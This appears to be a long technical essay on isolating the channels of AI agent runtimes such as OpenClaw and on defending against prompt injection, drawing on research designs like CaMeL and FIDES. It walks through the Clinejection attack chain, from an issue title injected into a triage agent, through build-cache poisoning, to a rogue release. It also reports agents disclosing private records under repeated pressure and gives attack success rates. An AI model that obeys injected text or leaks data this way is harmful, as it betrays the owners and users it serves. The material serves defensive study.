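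The experiment is weaker evidence of what happens when people share an agent, which OpenClaw supports for teams whose members trust each other. In an account of its security work, OpenClaw says that most of its hardening addresses multi-user threats that most users never face, and that those who face them are running the software in production. The experiment is a reasonable test of what those people risk if they overlook the requirement that members trust each other. Colleagues may also trust each other with a calendar but not want to share their mailboxes.

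The expanded privileges explain only part of the results. Administrator rights are unusual, and they increase the damage an agent can do to its own machine. But the disclosures by Ash and Jarvis involved permission to read the mailbox, which any assistant that manages email needs. The study's shell access was also less unusual than the dispute suggests, because OpenClaw skips the approval prompt for shell commands by default.

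Showing that OpenClaw is worse than its competitors would require a comparison, but a failure can be real without one. The objection about Moltbook has little bearing on the cases about authority, because the email disclosures and the impersonation happened through Discord.

According to AI Engineer's summary, Steinberger describes the three conditions in Willison's test as a risk of powerful agents in general. He thinks stronger models have become better at handling an isolated web page or email that the runtime marks as untrusted, but accepts that repeated, unrestricted interaction can still create openings for attack. The researcher who obtained the 124 records had that kind of access, and used it to keep rejecting Ash's suggestions until he got the list.

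### From a bug report to Cline's releases

Cline is a coding assistant that runs inside code editors. Unlike the agents in the experiment, it had outside customers, and its developers had recently celebrated five million installations. They work on it publicly on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, usually a bug report or feature request. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent built on Claude to sort and answer new issues.

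The security researcher adnanthekhan found a four-step path from this agent to Cline's releases, which he describes in *Clinejection*. Each step depended on something that two parts of the system shared.

The chain began with the agent's prompt. Cline's automation copied each new issue's title into the prompt, and its settings let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent by opening an issue. A stranger could therefore put text in the prompt alongside the developers' instructions.

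The agent also had a shell. In tests on a copy of the repository, an issue title containing instructions led the agent to run the researcher's code every time. But Cline had restricted the triage job's GitHub token, and the only other secret directly exposed there was a key for Anthropic's model service. The tokens for publishing Cline were in other jobs.

Those jobs shared a build cache with the triage job. A build cache stores files so that automated jobs don't have to download the same software packages each time. On GitHub, jobs that run on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if their developers never set them up to use it. Cline's triage job didn't need the cache but could write to it. The nightly job, which published a test version around 2 a.m. UTC, loaded packages from the cache and had access to the publishing tokens. A stranger who got code to run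 in the triage job could therefore tamper with those packages and get code to run in the nightly job too.

The last weakness was that anyone who obtained Cline's nightly release tokens could also publish a production release. The production release job did not read from the cache, and it used what looked like separate credentials. But the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher, and the same publisher owned both versions. The npm registry, where Cline distributed its command-line program, ties this kind of token to a package, and Cline used one package for both.

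| Link in the chain | What the two sides shared | Missing boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Issue to agent | The prompt | A separation between strangers' text and the developers' instructions |
| Agent to machine | The shell | A tool list limited to reading files and answering issues |
| Triage job to nightly job | The build cache | A rule that jobs with publishing tokens do not load files other jobs can change |
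| Nightly to production | Publishing rights | A separate publisher and package for nightly versions |

The agent was there to answer strangers, so Cline could not simply have stopped them from writing to it. The researcher instead recommended fixes for the other three links. Any one of them would have blocked the route to a production release that he described, although the last would have left people who installed the nightly version exposed.

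Only the first two links involved a language model. After that, the nightly job was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. It had permission to publish, and it ran files that someone without that permission could change. Cline later told the researcher that production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But someone with a valid token can bypass an approval step in the release job by publishing directly to the registry.

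### The token that stayed active

The researcher reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email. He followed up with a developer on 8 January, Cline's chief executive on 18 January and the company's security address on 7 February. He received only an automatic ticket number in reply. He published his account on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage agent the same day. It also stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and began replacing its credentials.

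On 10 February, the researcher received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier publishing token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases between 21 December and 9 February.

The reply about the tokens was wrong because someone at Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline published a clean replacement at 11:23 and marked the unauthorised version as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. It then revoked the exposed token. In its correction to the researcher, Cline acknowledged that it should have investigated his earlier warning more carefully.

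The unauthorised version of Cline differed from the previous release only in a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but developers who installed Cline in those eight hours got an agent runtime they had not asked for. Someone with the same access could have added a script that stole passwords or source code.

Nobody has shown publicly how the attacker got the token. The researcher found unusual failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by an attack tool he had written and released, so someone had probably tampered with the cache. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, but calls the initial route unclear. He also presumes, without proof, that the person behind the release on 17 February had exploited the flaw he reported.

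There is strong evidence that the route existed, because a researcher reproduced its first step, in which the agent ran a stranger's code, and Cline changed its setup in response. There is equally strong evidence that someone misused the token, because Cline admitted it despite the embarrassment. It is an inference that whoever misused the token got it by this route. Krebs on Security (2026) cited the attack in March to argue that operators must control who can talk to their agents. That advice addresses the first step of the attack, but Cline's users would also have been safer if the company had deleted the right token.

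### How common are these arrangements?

Neither event shows how many organisations run agents in a single trust space, and counts of reported flaws do not help much either. Steinberger said in his talk that OpenClaw had received 1,142 security advisories, 99 of them marked critical, and that many appeared to come from AI agents. That count reflects how many people and programs are looking for flaws in OpenClaw, not how many users have been harmed.

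Surveys of companies address the question more directly, but the firms that fund them often sell products meant to fix the problem. An advertisement in the security newsletter tl;dr sec cites a survey of 205 chief information security officers. The survey reports that 92% of organisations were putting AI into production and that 67% still relied on static credentials, which stay valid until someone replaces them. Organisations with "over-privileged" AI systems reported a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those that enforced least privilege.

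The advertisement does not define an incident or explain how the survey decided which systems had too many privileges. Even with good definitions, the comparison would be hard to interpret. Companies that give AI broad access may also use AI more, which creates more opportunities for incidents. A company that has had an incident may look harder at its permissions afterwards and find they were too broad.

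The 67% figure for static credentials is easier to believe, since long-lived keys are convenient. If the 205 officers were a random sample, which the advertisement does not claim, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. But the figure does not show how many companies have a shared trust space. A company can keep a static key in an agent that only the owner can reach, or issue short-lived credentials to an agent that acts on requests from anyone. Measuring the problem would require asking companies which channels can reach an agent, which actions its credentials allow, and whether any software outside the model checks which channels may trigger which actions.

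## What would it take to isolate one channel from another?

A compartment is a group of channels with its own context, memory, files, tools and credentials. Software outside the model keeps it apart from other compartments. Two compartments are isolated if removing every input to one leaves the other's actions unchanged. This test comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), which defines noninterference as the property that nothing one group of users does affects what another group can see.

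Let *w* be a sequence of inputs to the whole system, and let *w* − *A* be the same sequence without the inputs to compartment *A*. Then *A* does not interfere with compartment *B* if, for every possible *w*,

actions of *B* given *w* = actions of *B* given *w* − *A*.

Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference for machines that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so for an agent, the probability of each output on one channel needs to be the same with or without the other channel's inputs.

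The small firm's Monday email fails the test because, without it, the owner's payment on Tuesday would have gone to the real supplier. The support inbox therefore interferes with the owner's chat. The email contained no instruction and the owner was entitled to request the payment, but neither fact affects the result. The test doesn't require anyone to judge whether a text looks like an attack.

Interference can run in either direction. Preventing the inbox from interfering with the owner's compartment stops strangers from influencing payments. Preventing interference in the other direction keeps anything the owner tells the assistant out of replies to customers.

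The firm doesn't want complete noninterference, because the owner will eventually ask what customers complained about this week, and the answer has to depend on the inbox. Shared computers don't normally provide it either, since two programs on one processor slow each other down. A practical goal is to list the information flows the firm needs between channels, check each one, and require noninterference everywhere else.

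An operator can look for leaks by replaying the owner's messages on two copies of the system, one with the support emails and one without, and comparing the tool calls. A difference that persists over many runs reveals a leak. Matching results show only that those particular emails had no effect, so to establish isolation the operator also has to examine what the compartments share.

### What compartments must not share

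*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of OpenClaw's design, describes how hostile text can spread between sessions through stored state, between channels through the gateway, and between users through messages. According to the review, such attacks need shared state, weak isolation, or later access to a context that the hostile text has shaped. Each shared layer can supply one of these conditions.

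Verifying the sender's identity matters most, because it determines which compartment a message enters. If a stranger passes as the owner, the runtime gives the stranger the owner's history, files and tools, no matter how well it isolates them from other users. This can happen when the runtime identifies senders by display names, which can be changed. It can also happen when accounts are linked. OpenClaw lets an operator map a person's accounts on several platforms to one identity, so that they share a session. Anyone who takes over the least secure of the owner's linked accounts can then write as the owner.

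Each compartment needs its own conversation history. In OpenClaw, the `session.dmScope` setting controls how direct-message histories are separated. The recommended value, `per-channel-peer`, separates them by channel and sender.

The agent's long-term notes are files in its workspace, so they stay shared even when an operator changes the session settings to separate histories. For example, OpenClaw keeps the transcripts of incognito threads off the disk and deletes them within 24 hours, but a tool call in such a thread can still write information from it to a file.

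Each compartment needs its own notes and folders, or a shared folder that only one compartment can change. With a read-only copy of the price list, the support compartment could answer customers but couldn't leave text there for the owner's compartment to read.

Each compartment also needs its own list of tools, and no tool on the list should be able to do what the excluded tools do, as a shell often can.

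Programs that run as the same operating-system user can usually read each other's files. OpenClaw gives each agent its own transcript database, but by default it stores them all under one folder in the user's home directory. A support agent with an unsandboxed shell could open the owner's database as an ordinary file, bypassing any limits on the session tools.

The process that checks file access also matters. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied run this check at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who gains control of that code can therefore avoid the check.

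Two compartments that share nothing on the host can still communicate if both have unrestricted network access, because one can post text on a website for the other to read.

Caches can carry files between compartments in the same way, as Cline's build cache did between the triage job and the nightly release. Developers add caches to save time and may not think of them as a means of communication. A sample configuration in OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* gives a build agent write access to a cache folder on the host. That is harmless for one agent, but a second agent using the same folder could receive files that the first had changed.

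Compartments that share a browser profile also share its logged-in accounts. OpenClaw can run a browser in a container for sandboxed agents, but the setting `allowHostControl` also lets them use the host's browser, including any accounts the owner is logged in to there.

A scheduled task should run in the compartment that created it, with no more than that compartment's permissions. OpenClaw's *Session tools* describes a rule like this for some delayed work. If a shell command finishes after the original turn ends, the follow-up turn keeps the authority of the person who started it. When an agent creates a session, the new session also inherits the sandbox requirement and tool policy of the turn that created it. Scheduled jobs follow separate authority rules, so an operator has to check those as well.

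### Five designs in order of strength

The table lists several ways operators can divide a runtime, from weakest to strongest, as OpenClaw implements them. Each row adds to the separation in the row above.

| Design | What it adds | What the compartments still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | Separate conversation histories | Memory files, tools, credentials, gateway and host |
| Separate agents with tool lists | Different tools for each agent | The gateway, the operating-system user and, by default, access to each other's sessions |
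| Sandboxed tools | Limits on the files, processes and networks that tools can reach | The gateway, with its channel connections and stored credentials |
| A gateway per compartment, each in a container | Separate memory, credentials, channel accounts and gateway processes | The host's kernel and administrator |
| A machine per compartment | Separate kernels and, if different people run them, separate administrators | Any outside service that both can reach |

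The order holds only if the operator configures each design carefully. A separate machine with a copy of every credential would protect the firm's payments less well than a separate agent with no payment tool and no shell.

### How far an OpenClaw agent can reach

Suppose the firm creates one agent for the owner and another for the support inbox, both on the same gateway. The support agent has no payment tool, but by default it can still search the owner's transcripts and send messages to the owner's agent.

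`tools.sessions.visibility` controls which sessions an agent can see through its session tools. With `self`, it can see only the current session. `tree` adds sessions that the current one started, `agent` covers every session of the same agent, and `all` covers every session on the gateway.

OpenClaw's documentation now lists `all` as the default, while a third-party copy of its earlier documentation lists `tree`. The project appears to have widened the default, so an operator who relied on `tree` should set it explicitly in the configuration.

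Access to old transcripts can expose secrets as well as conversation. According to OpenClaw, the tool that reads a session's history returns text without masking secrets. If the owner once pasted a password into the private chat, a support agent with the default access could retrieve it.

To separate agents on one gateway, OpenClaw recommends setting visibility to `agent` or `self`, and warns that `tree` can still include some of other agents' sessions. Operators can also list which agents may contact each other in `tools.agentToAgent.allow`, or turn off contact between agents. OpenClaw's audit command reports the broad defaults as information, and as a warning only if it finds signs that the gateway serves people who are trusted to different degrees.

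Sandboxing restricts access in only one direction. By default, a sandboxed session can see only itself and the sessions it started, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcript. If the firm sandboxes the support agent and leaves the owner's agent on the host, the support agent can't read the owner's conversations, but the owner's agent can still read the support conversations, including any text that strangers put there. This closes one route for leaks to customers, but a customer could still influence a payment through that text.

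### What a sandbox leaves outside

OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, which it describes as "not a perfect security boundary". The sandbox runs tools such as the shell and the file editor in a container, while the gateway stays on the host. With the default settings for Docker, the container has no network connection and uses its own workspace instead of the agent's normal one.

The `non-main` mode sandboxes every session except the main one. An owner might choose it to keep full access in private while restricting group chats, but direct messages from everyone go to the main session unless the operator changes `session.dmScope`. With that default, commands from a colleague's direct message would run on the host, while commands from the same colleague's message in the team chat would run in a container.

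Operators also choose how many containers to create. By default, each agent has one container, so two conversations with the same agent can exchange files through it. Giving each session its own container removes this route. Operators can instead put all sandboxed sessions in one container, which protects the host but does little to separate the sessions.

An operator can weaken the sandbox by mounting host folders inside it or permitting "elevated" commands that run outside it. OpenClaw blocks some dangerous mounts, including common credential folders, but each remaining exception needs the same scrutiny as a tool.

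NemoClaw restricts all of OpenClaw, not only its tools, a design that Pirch and colleagues call a wrapper. A wrapper can limit which files and network addresses the agent can access without rewriting the agent. But all four agents in their study, including NemoClaw, put trusted and untrusted text in the same model context, so restricting the whole agent doesn't separate the channels inside it.

### Why hostile users need separate gateways

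Even with all these settings, OpenClaw requires separate gateways for users who might attack one another. The gateway runs outside the sandbox and holds the channel connections and credentials. Anyone who logs in as an operator is trusted with the whole gateway, and anyone who can edit its configuration can reverse the restrictions.

An OpenClaw operator can assign teammates named roles that limit what their connections can do. The runtime can also ask for approval before it runs a shell command. OpenClaw classifies the roles as guardrails for collaboration and the approvals as guardrails for the operator's intentions. An approval covers the exact request and, as far as possible, the local files named in it, but it can't cover every other file that a script might load as it runs.

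OpenClaw points out that private histories and memories don't give each person separate permissions on the host. The project closes bug reports that assume hostile users on one gateway, so an operator who relies on separation between those users may be relying on something the developers don't intend to fix.

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool, Fleet, that creates a complete gateway for each customer or organisation. Each gateway, called a "cell", runs in its own container with separate stored data, credentials, workspace and channel accounts. Fleet removes each container's special kernel privileges and limits its memory, processor time and number of processes. It also puts each cell on its own network, so cells cannot contact each other directly at their container addresses.

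Cells do not share channel accounts or a router for incoming messages. If the firm used one cell for the team and another for customers, each would need its own account on any platform they both used. This is less convenient than one account for everything, but the account that receives a message determines its compartment, so no shared router is needed to sort messages.

Fleet leaves outbound connections open, so an operator who wants to stop a cell from sending data to arbitrary addresses has to add network restrictions separately. The host's administrator can read every cell's data and access tokens, so every customer has to trust that person.

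For stronger isolation from the host during riskier work, OpenClaw suggests running cells in small virtual machines or using container software such as gVisor or Kata Containers. Customers who don't trust the same administrator need separate virtual or physical machines with separate administration.

A container does not by itself guarantee isolation. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests by IBM researchers on proprietary agent products in 2025. The containers in one product, a chatbot builder, kept data from earlier runs, which could expose one user's files to another. They also did not restrict outbound traffic. The other product was a coding assistant whose container could reach storage with copies of repositories other than the one under attack.

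The developers had assumed that their cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted ordinary applications. Those applications had fixed functions, while the agents could write and run new code in response to outside text. Two products are too few to estimate how common these faults are, but both companies missed them despite having formal review processes.

### Research designs and what their developers tested

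In 2025, Wu, Roesner and colleagues presented IsolateGPT, an early research design for isolating parts of an agent. They wanted to protect people whose assistants use apps from several developers. In a conventional assistant, all the apps' descriptions and results enter the same model context, so a malicious app can influence how the assistant uses the others.

IsolateGPT puts a trusted program, the hub, between the user and the apps. The hub chooses an app to handle each user request. Each app runs in its own isolated environment with its own model instance and memory. Apps cannot contact one another directly, so a request from one app to another goes through the hub, and the user can refuse it.

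Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a similar assistant that had no isolation. They reported that IsolateGPT protected against many of the attacks they tried, with no loss of functionality. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for three-quarters of the test queries, and more for the rest. These results show that the slowdown from isolation can be acceptable when each request needs only a few apps.

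IsolateGPT isolates apps from each other, but the small firm needs to isolate channels. If one email app handles both the owner's messages and the public's, isolating that app from the calendar does not separate the two groups of messages. The firm could run two copies of the email app, but it would then have to make sure each message reached the right copy.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) applies IsolateGPT's principle to containers. Agyn is an open-source platform for organisations that run many agents. It creates a separate instance of an agent for each conversation, with one user and one task. By default, Agyn shuts down the instance after the conversation has been idle for five minutes, but keeps its files and attaches them to a new instance when the next message arrives.

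Agyn also runs the agent's program and each tool server in separate containers, each with its own files and processes. The platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it, usually the one with the tool. Each running agent gets its own network identity, and policies outside the model determine which services that identity can contact.

This would keep the owner's conversation apart from a customer's more thoroughly than OpenClaw sessions do. It would not separate the owner's words from a web page the agent reads during the same task. The agent could still misuse a tool it has permission to call, even though it never sees the tool's secret.

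Benkovich and Valkov claim that, in their platform Agyn, even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services, but they don't report testing this with attacks. Their only evaluation is a table comparing the features of five platforms. They filled it in themselves, and only Agyn has every feature. One of the marks in the table can mean either partial support or that they didn't know.

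Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, propose a more comprehensive design. Every exchange between an agent and its model, tools or stored memory would pass through a security layer outside the agent. When several policies apply, AgentKernel would permit only the actions that all of them allow:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context).

In the firm's single runtime, each channel gets every permission that any channel has. Under AgentKernel's rule, an agent handling a support email could use only the email tool, even if the developer and operator permitted all six tools.

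For tools that run on the computer, AgentKernel would give each task its own group of processes and a list of permitted files and network addresses. It would enforce the list through eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel that can monitor and restrict what programs do. The same restrictions would apply to any program a tool started.

Each agent's memory would be private by default, and each item in it would be labelled for trustworthiness and confidentiality. Labelling a whole session would be safer, but one web excerpt could then make everything the agent learned in that session unusable. Labelling individual items avoids this but requires the system to work out which source each item came from. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text to confuse this step and get an item a more trusted label than it deserves.

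The paper's security argument lists properties that the system should always maintain and explains how the design would maintain them. The paper does not list any experiment among its contributions. The argument assumes that agents have no route around the security layer and that the operating system's kernel is sound, and it excludes leaks through timing or power use. An installation that left one old credential where the agent could read it would violate the first assumption.

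Chrome isolates its in-browser agent in a related way, by web origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers already use to keep sites apart. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes two sets of origins for each task: those the agent may read, and those where it may also click and type. A gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides whether an origin is relevant enough to add.

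If the owner asked such an agent to compare printers, a malicious shop page could not by itself add the owner's bank to the permitted sites. But some tasks need both an untrusted site and an important account. Once both are in the permitted sets, text from the site can influence what the agent does in the account. The limits therefore depend on how narrowly the gating function interprets the task.

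### Three compartments for the small firm

The firm could put the owner's chat, the team chat and the support inbox in separate compartments, and install in each only the tools that the owner's table allows. The owner's compartment would have all six tools, the team's would have file search, code and the calendar, and support's would have only email.

Web pages have no compartment of their own, because the assistant reads them while it is doing something for someone else. A page can therefore try to use any tool in a compartment that fetches it. If *T(k)* is the set of tools in compartment *k*, then

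*R*(web pages) = the union of *T(k)* over every compartment *k* that may browse.

If all three compartments may browse, the total falls from 24 pairs to 16. The six unwanted pairs that remain connect web pages to the owner's six tools.

| Arrangement | Owner's chat | Team chat | Support inbox | Web pages | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trust space | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Three compartments, all may browse | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
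| Only team and support may browse | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Only the team may browse | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| None of the three may browse | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Taking browsing away from the owner's compartment removes the shell and payment pairs, which are among the most dangerous. Web pages can still reach the team's three tools and support's email tool, so 14 pairs remain. Support can probably answer customers from a price list and standard replies, and taking browsing away from it too would leave 13 pairs.

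Those 13 include three unwanted pairs, which connect pages that the team's compartment reads to file search, code and the calendar. The code pair is the most serious, but file search is a risk even without an email tool, since web requests can carry private text out. The firm could limit the team's browsing to a few sites, such as the documentation for the software it uses, and block other outbound addresses.

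A ban on browsing has to cover the shell as well as the browser, since a shell command can download a page. The owner's compartment must have network access for email, code, calendar and payment services, so it needs a firewall that blocks everything else.

The count is also correct only if nothing moves between compartments indirectly. If the owner and the team both search a folder that the team's agent can write to, content from a web page could still reach the payment tool through a saved file. The owner's compartment could publish a read-only copy for the team, but then the owner's agent would not see documents the team had added. To let those documents into the owner's compartment, the firm would have to check each transfer.

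Removing browsing creates the same difficulty when the owner asks the assistant to look up a supplier's opening hours and put them in the calendar. Another compartment with no important tools could fetch the page, but its answer would have to enter the owner's compartment. If the answer included the full text of the page, the stranger's words would again be in the same context as the payment tool. If software outside the model accepted only two times of day, the page could still supply the wrong hours, but not an instruction to pay an invoice.

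## How can an agent use text from a stranger without obeying it?

Suppose a printing company emails the small firm an invoice, and the owner asks the assistant to pay it. The amount and account number are in the stranger's email, and the payment tool is in the owner's compartment. The assistant can't pay the invoice if nothing may pass between compartments, but if the runtime copies the whole email into the owner's conversation, the stranger's words are in the same context as the payment tool.

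The owner needs the email to supply two facts and nothing else. Developers can try to teach the model to ignore instructions in documents. They can also use software outside the model to limit what the email can affect, even if the model follows an instruction in it.

### Relying on the model

Some developers mark a stranger's text so that the model can recognise it. Spotlighting does this by putting delimiters around the text or encoding it in an unusual form. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the text. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied usually also have safety rules in their instruction files, but later text in the same context can override those rules.

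Other developers train the model to rank instructions by source, placing those from the developer and the user above anything in a tool's output. They show it examples in which a document contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's, and adjust the model until it follows the user.

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack applications. It gives an agent ordinary tasks and hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) ran three models once on each of AgentDojo's 629 attack cases. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

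| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 49.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 30.8% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 28.7% | 22.5% |

Repeating the request halved the rate for Qwen but made little difference for GPT-4.1. Spotlighting barely changed any of the rates, and differences of two or three points in a single run could be due to chance.

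Attack success rates vary widely with the model and the attack. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that, of 576 attacks on DeepSeek-chat in AgentDojo's banking application, 4.3% succeeded with no defence and 1.9% with a hardened prompt. None of these four models is among the strongest of 2026, and stronger models may well resist more of the same attacks.

As with repeated emails to the support inbox, even a low success rate adds up. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

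1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same text again may fail for the same reason each time, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than these figures. In AutoDojo, an extension of the benchmark, a second model rewrites each attack over six rounds after finding out whether the last version worked. Hempel and colleagues cite results in which 52.4% of those attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini and 46.8% against the same model with spotlighting.

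*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 published defences after being adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

AgentDojo also includes a defence called the tool filter, which has the model list the tools it will need at the start of a task and removes the others. In the tests in *The Same Zero*, no attack got past the filter, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. The filter would not protect the invoice payment, because the task needs the same tool that an attacker would want to misuse.

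Training and delimiters are still worth using because they reduce the number of bad tool calls that other software has to catch. But the owner can't treat them as permission checks on a payment, because a stranger can choose the wording of the email and send as many emails as they like.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

A provenance label is a tag the runtime keeps to record where a piece of data came from and what it may influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) attaches two such labels to every message, tool result and tool argument. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an attacker could have written the data and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

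When an agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind:

- integrity(*x*, *y*) = trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted
- readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If the owner and Ana may read a contract, and Ana and Ben may read a price list, only Ana may read a summary of both. If a sentence from a stranger's email also goes into the summary, the summary becomes untrusted.

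Before each tool call, software outside the model compares these labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The integrity policy lets the agent take a consequential action, such as paying an invoice, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy lets the agent send data only to people on the data's list of readers. A stranger's text can still trigger an email under the confidentiality policy, but the email can't include a contract that its recipient isn't allowed to read.

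Labelling the model's output is the hard part, because software can't reliably tell which parts of the context led to a given tool call. The safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. The printing company's email would then make every later tool call in the conversation untrusted, including payments that have nothing to do with printing.

### A planner that never reads the email

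One way to do this is to keep the stranger's text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a system with two models. The planner takes the user's requests and can call tools, while a quarantined reader with no tools processes text from strangers. An ordinary program, the controller, passes values between the two models.

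For the invoice, the system would work as follows:

1. The planner receives the owner's request and asks for the printing company's latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under the name `$VAR1`, and gives the planner only that name.
3. The planner asks the reader to find the account number in `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the reader the full email and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
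5. The planner requests a payment to `$VAR2`, and the controller puts in the stored number and calls the payment tool.

An instruction hidden in the email can mislead the reader, but the reader can't call tools. The planner can, but it never reads the email, so the email cannot add a step to the plan. Willison allows the planner to see the reader's answer in one case, when the reader picks it from a fixed list of categories. The controller can check that the answer is on the list before showing it to the planner.

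The design assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy, so it gives no protection when the user pastes in a stranger's text. It also assumes that the controller never passes the reader's free text to the planner by mistake. The text the system displays could also contain a trick aimed at the user instead of the model. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

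Willison published no test of the design, but Costa and colleagues tested a stricter version with no reader. Its planner never sees tool results, so it can only pass them along unread or guess what they contain. No attack took control of this planner in their AgentDojo runs. Using GPT-4o, it completed 57.4% of the banking tasks and 38.1% of the Slack tasks, while an ordinary agent completed 98.8% and 93.3%.

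The last step of the invoice example has a more serious weakness. A misleading email can make the reader store the attacker's account number in `$VAR2`. The planner would then send the money to the attacker while following the owner's plan exactly.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. In Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, he explains how it works. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

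```
email = get_latest_email("Marsh Printing")
bill = ask_reader("Find the amount and account number", email)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records how each value was made. Because `bill` comes from `email`, and `email` comes from a stranger, the interpreter tags the amount and the account number as untrusted. A tag records the sources of a value and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though they work differently from the tickets Hardy recommended. Before the interpreter calls a tool, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

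Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a policy that fits this case:

call to send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is untrusted.

Under this policy, the interpreter would stop the program at its last line. The payment would need either account details from a better source or the owner's approval.

CaMeL's security claim, as stated in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), is that the planner fixes the possible sequences of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data. If the planner wrote branches, that data can influence which one runs, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL's policies then limit the values that go into each call.

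The claim holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the labels on tool results are correct, and someone has written suitable policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain those policies and that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces the work an agent can do. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the reduction in the original evaluation as comparatively modest, but later tests that enforced CaMeL's policies found a much larger one. In the tests by Hempel and colleagues, an agent using GPT-4.1 completed 82.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and 38.0% with CaMeL, while the share of successful attacks fell from 47.0% to 0.2%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. For this run, the researchers had to adapt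 CaMeL's published code to their own test setup, which may have affected the result.

CaMeL's policies seem to account for much of the drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with policy checks on, with each of the two models tested. The paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many, about the same as CaMeL with its policies off. Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without a person present, so nobody could approve the actions that CaMeL blocked. A firm whose owner answered CaMeL's approval requests would complete more tasks than these figures suggest.

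CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can run for some time before the interpreter stops it. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a finite set of states and tests every path through them against rules about order, such as "no payment before a confirmation". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planner, which can try to repair the program.

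*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argued that several features of Python make such advance checks difficult. CaMeLoT handles part of the problem by treating a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject a safe program.

### FIDES

A CaMeL program has to cover in advance everything the task might need. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent. After each call, FIDES compares the labels on the result with the label of the conversation so far. It shows the planner the parts that would leave the conversation's label unchanged and hides the rest in named variables. For an email, the planner might see the date and the verified sender but only a variable name in place of the body.

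The planner can ask a quarantined reader about a hidden variable and require an answer in a fixed format, which FIDES can record in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text. The planner can also open a variable and read it in full, but the whole conversation then takes on the variable's label.

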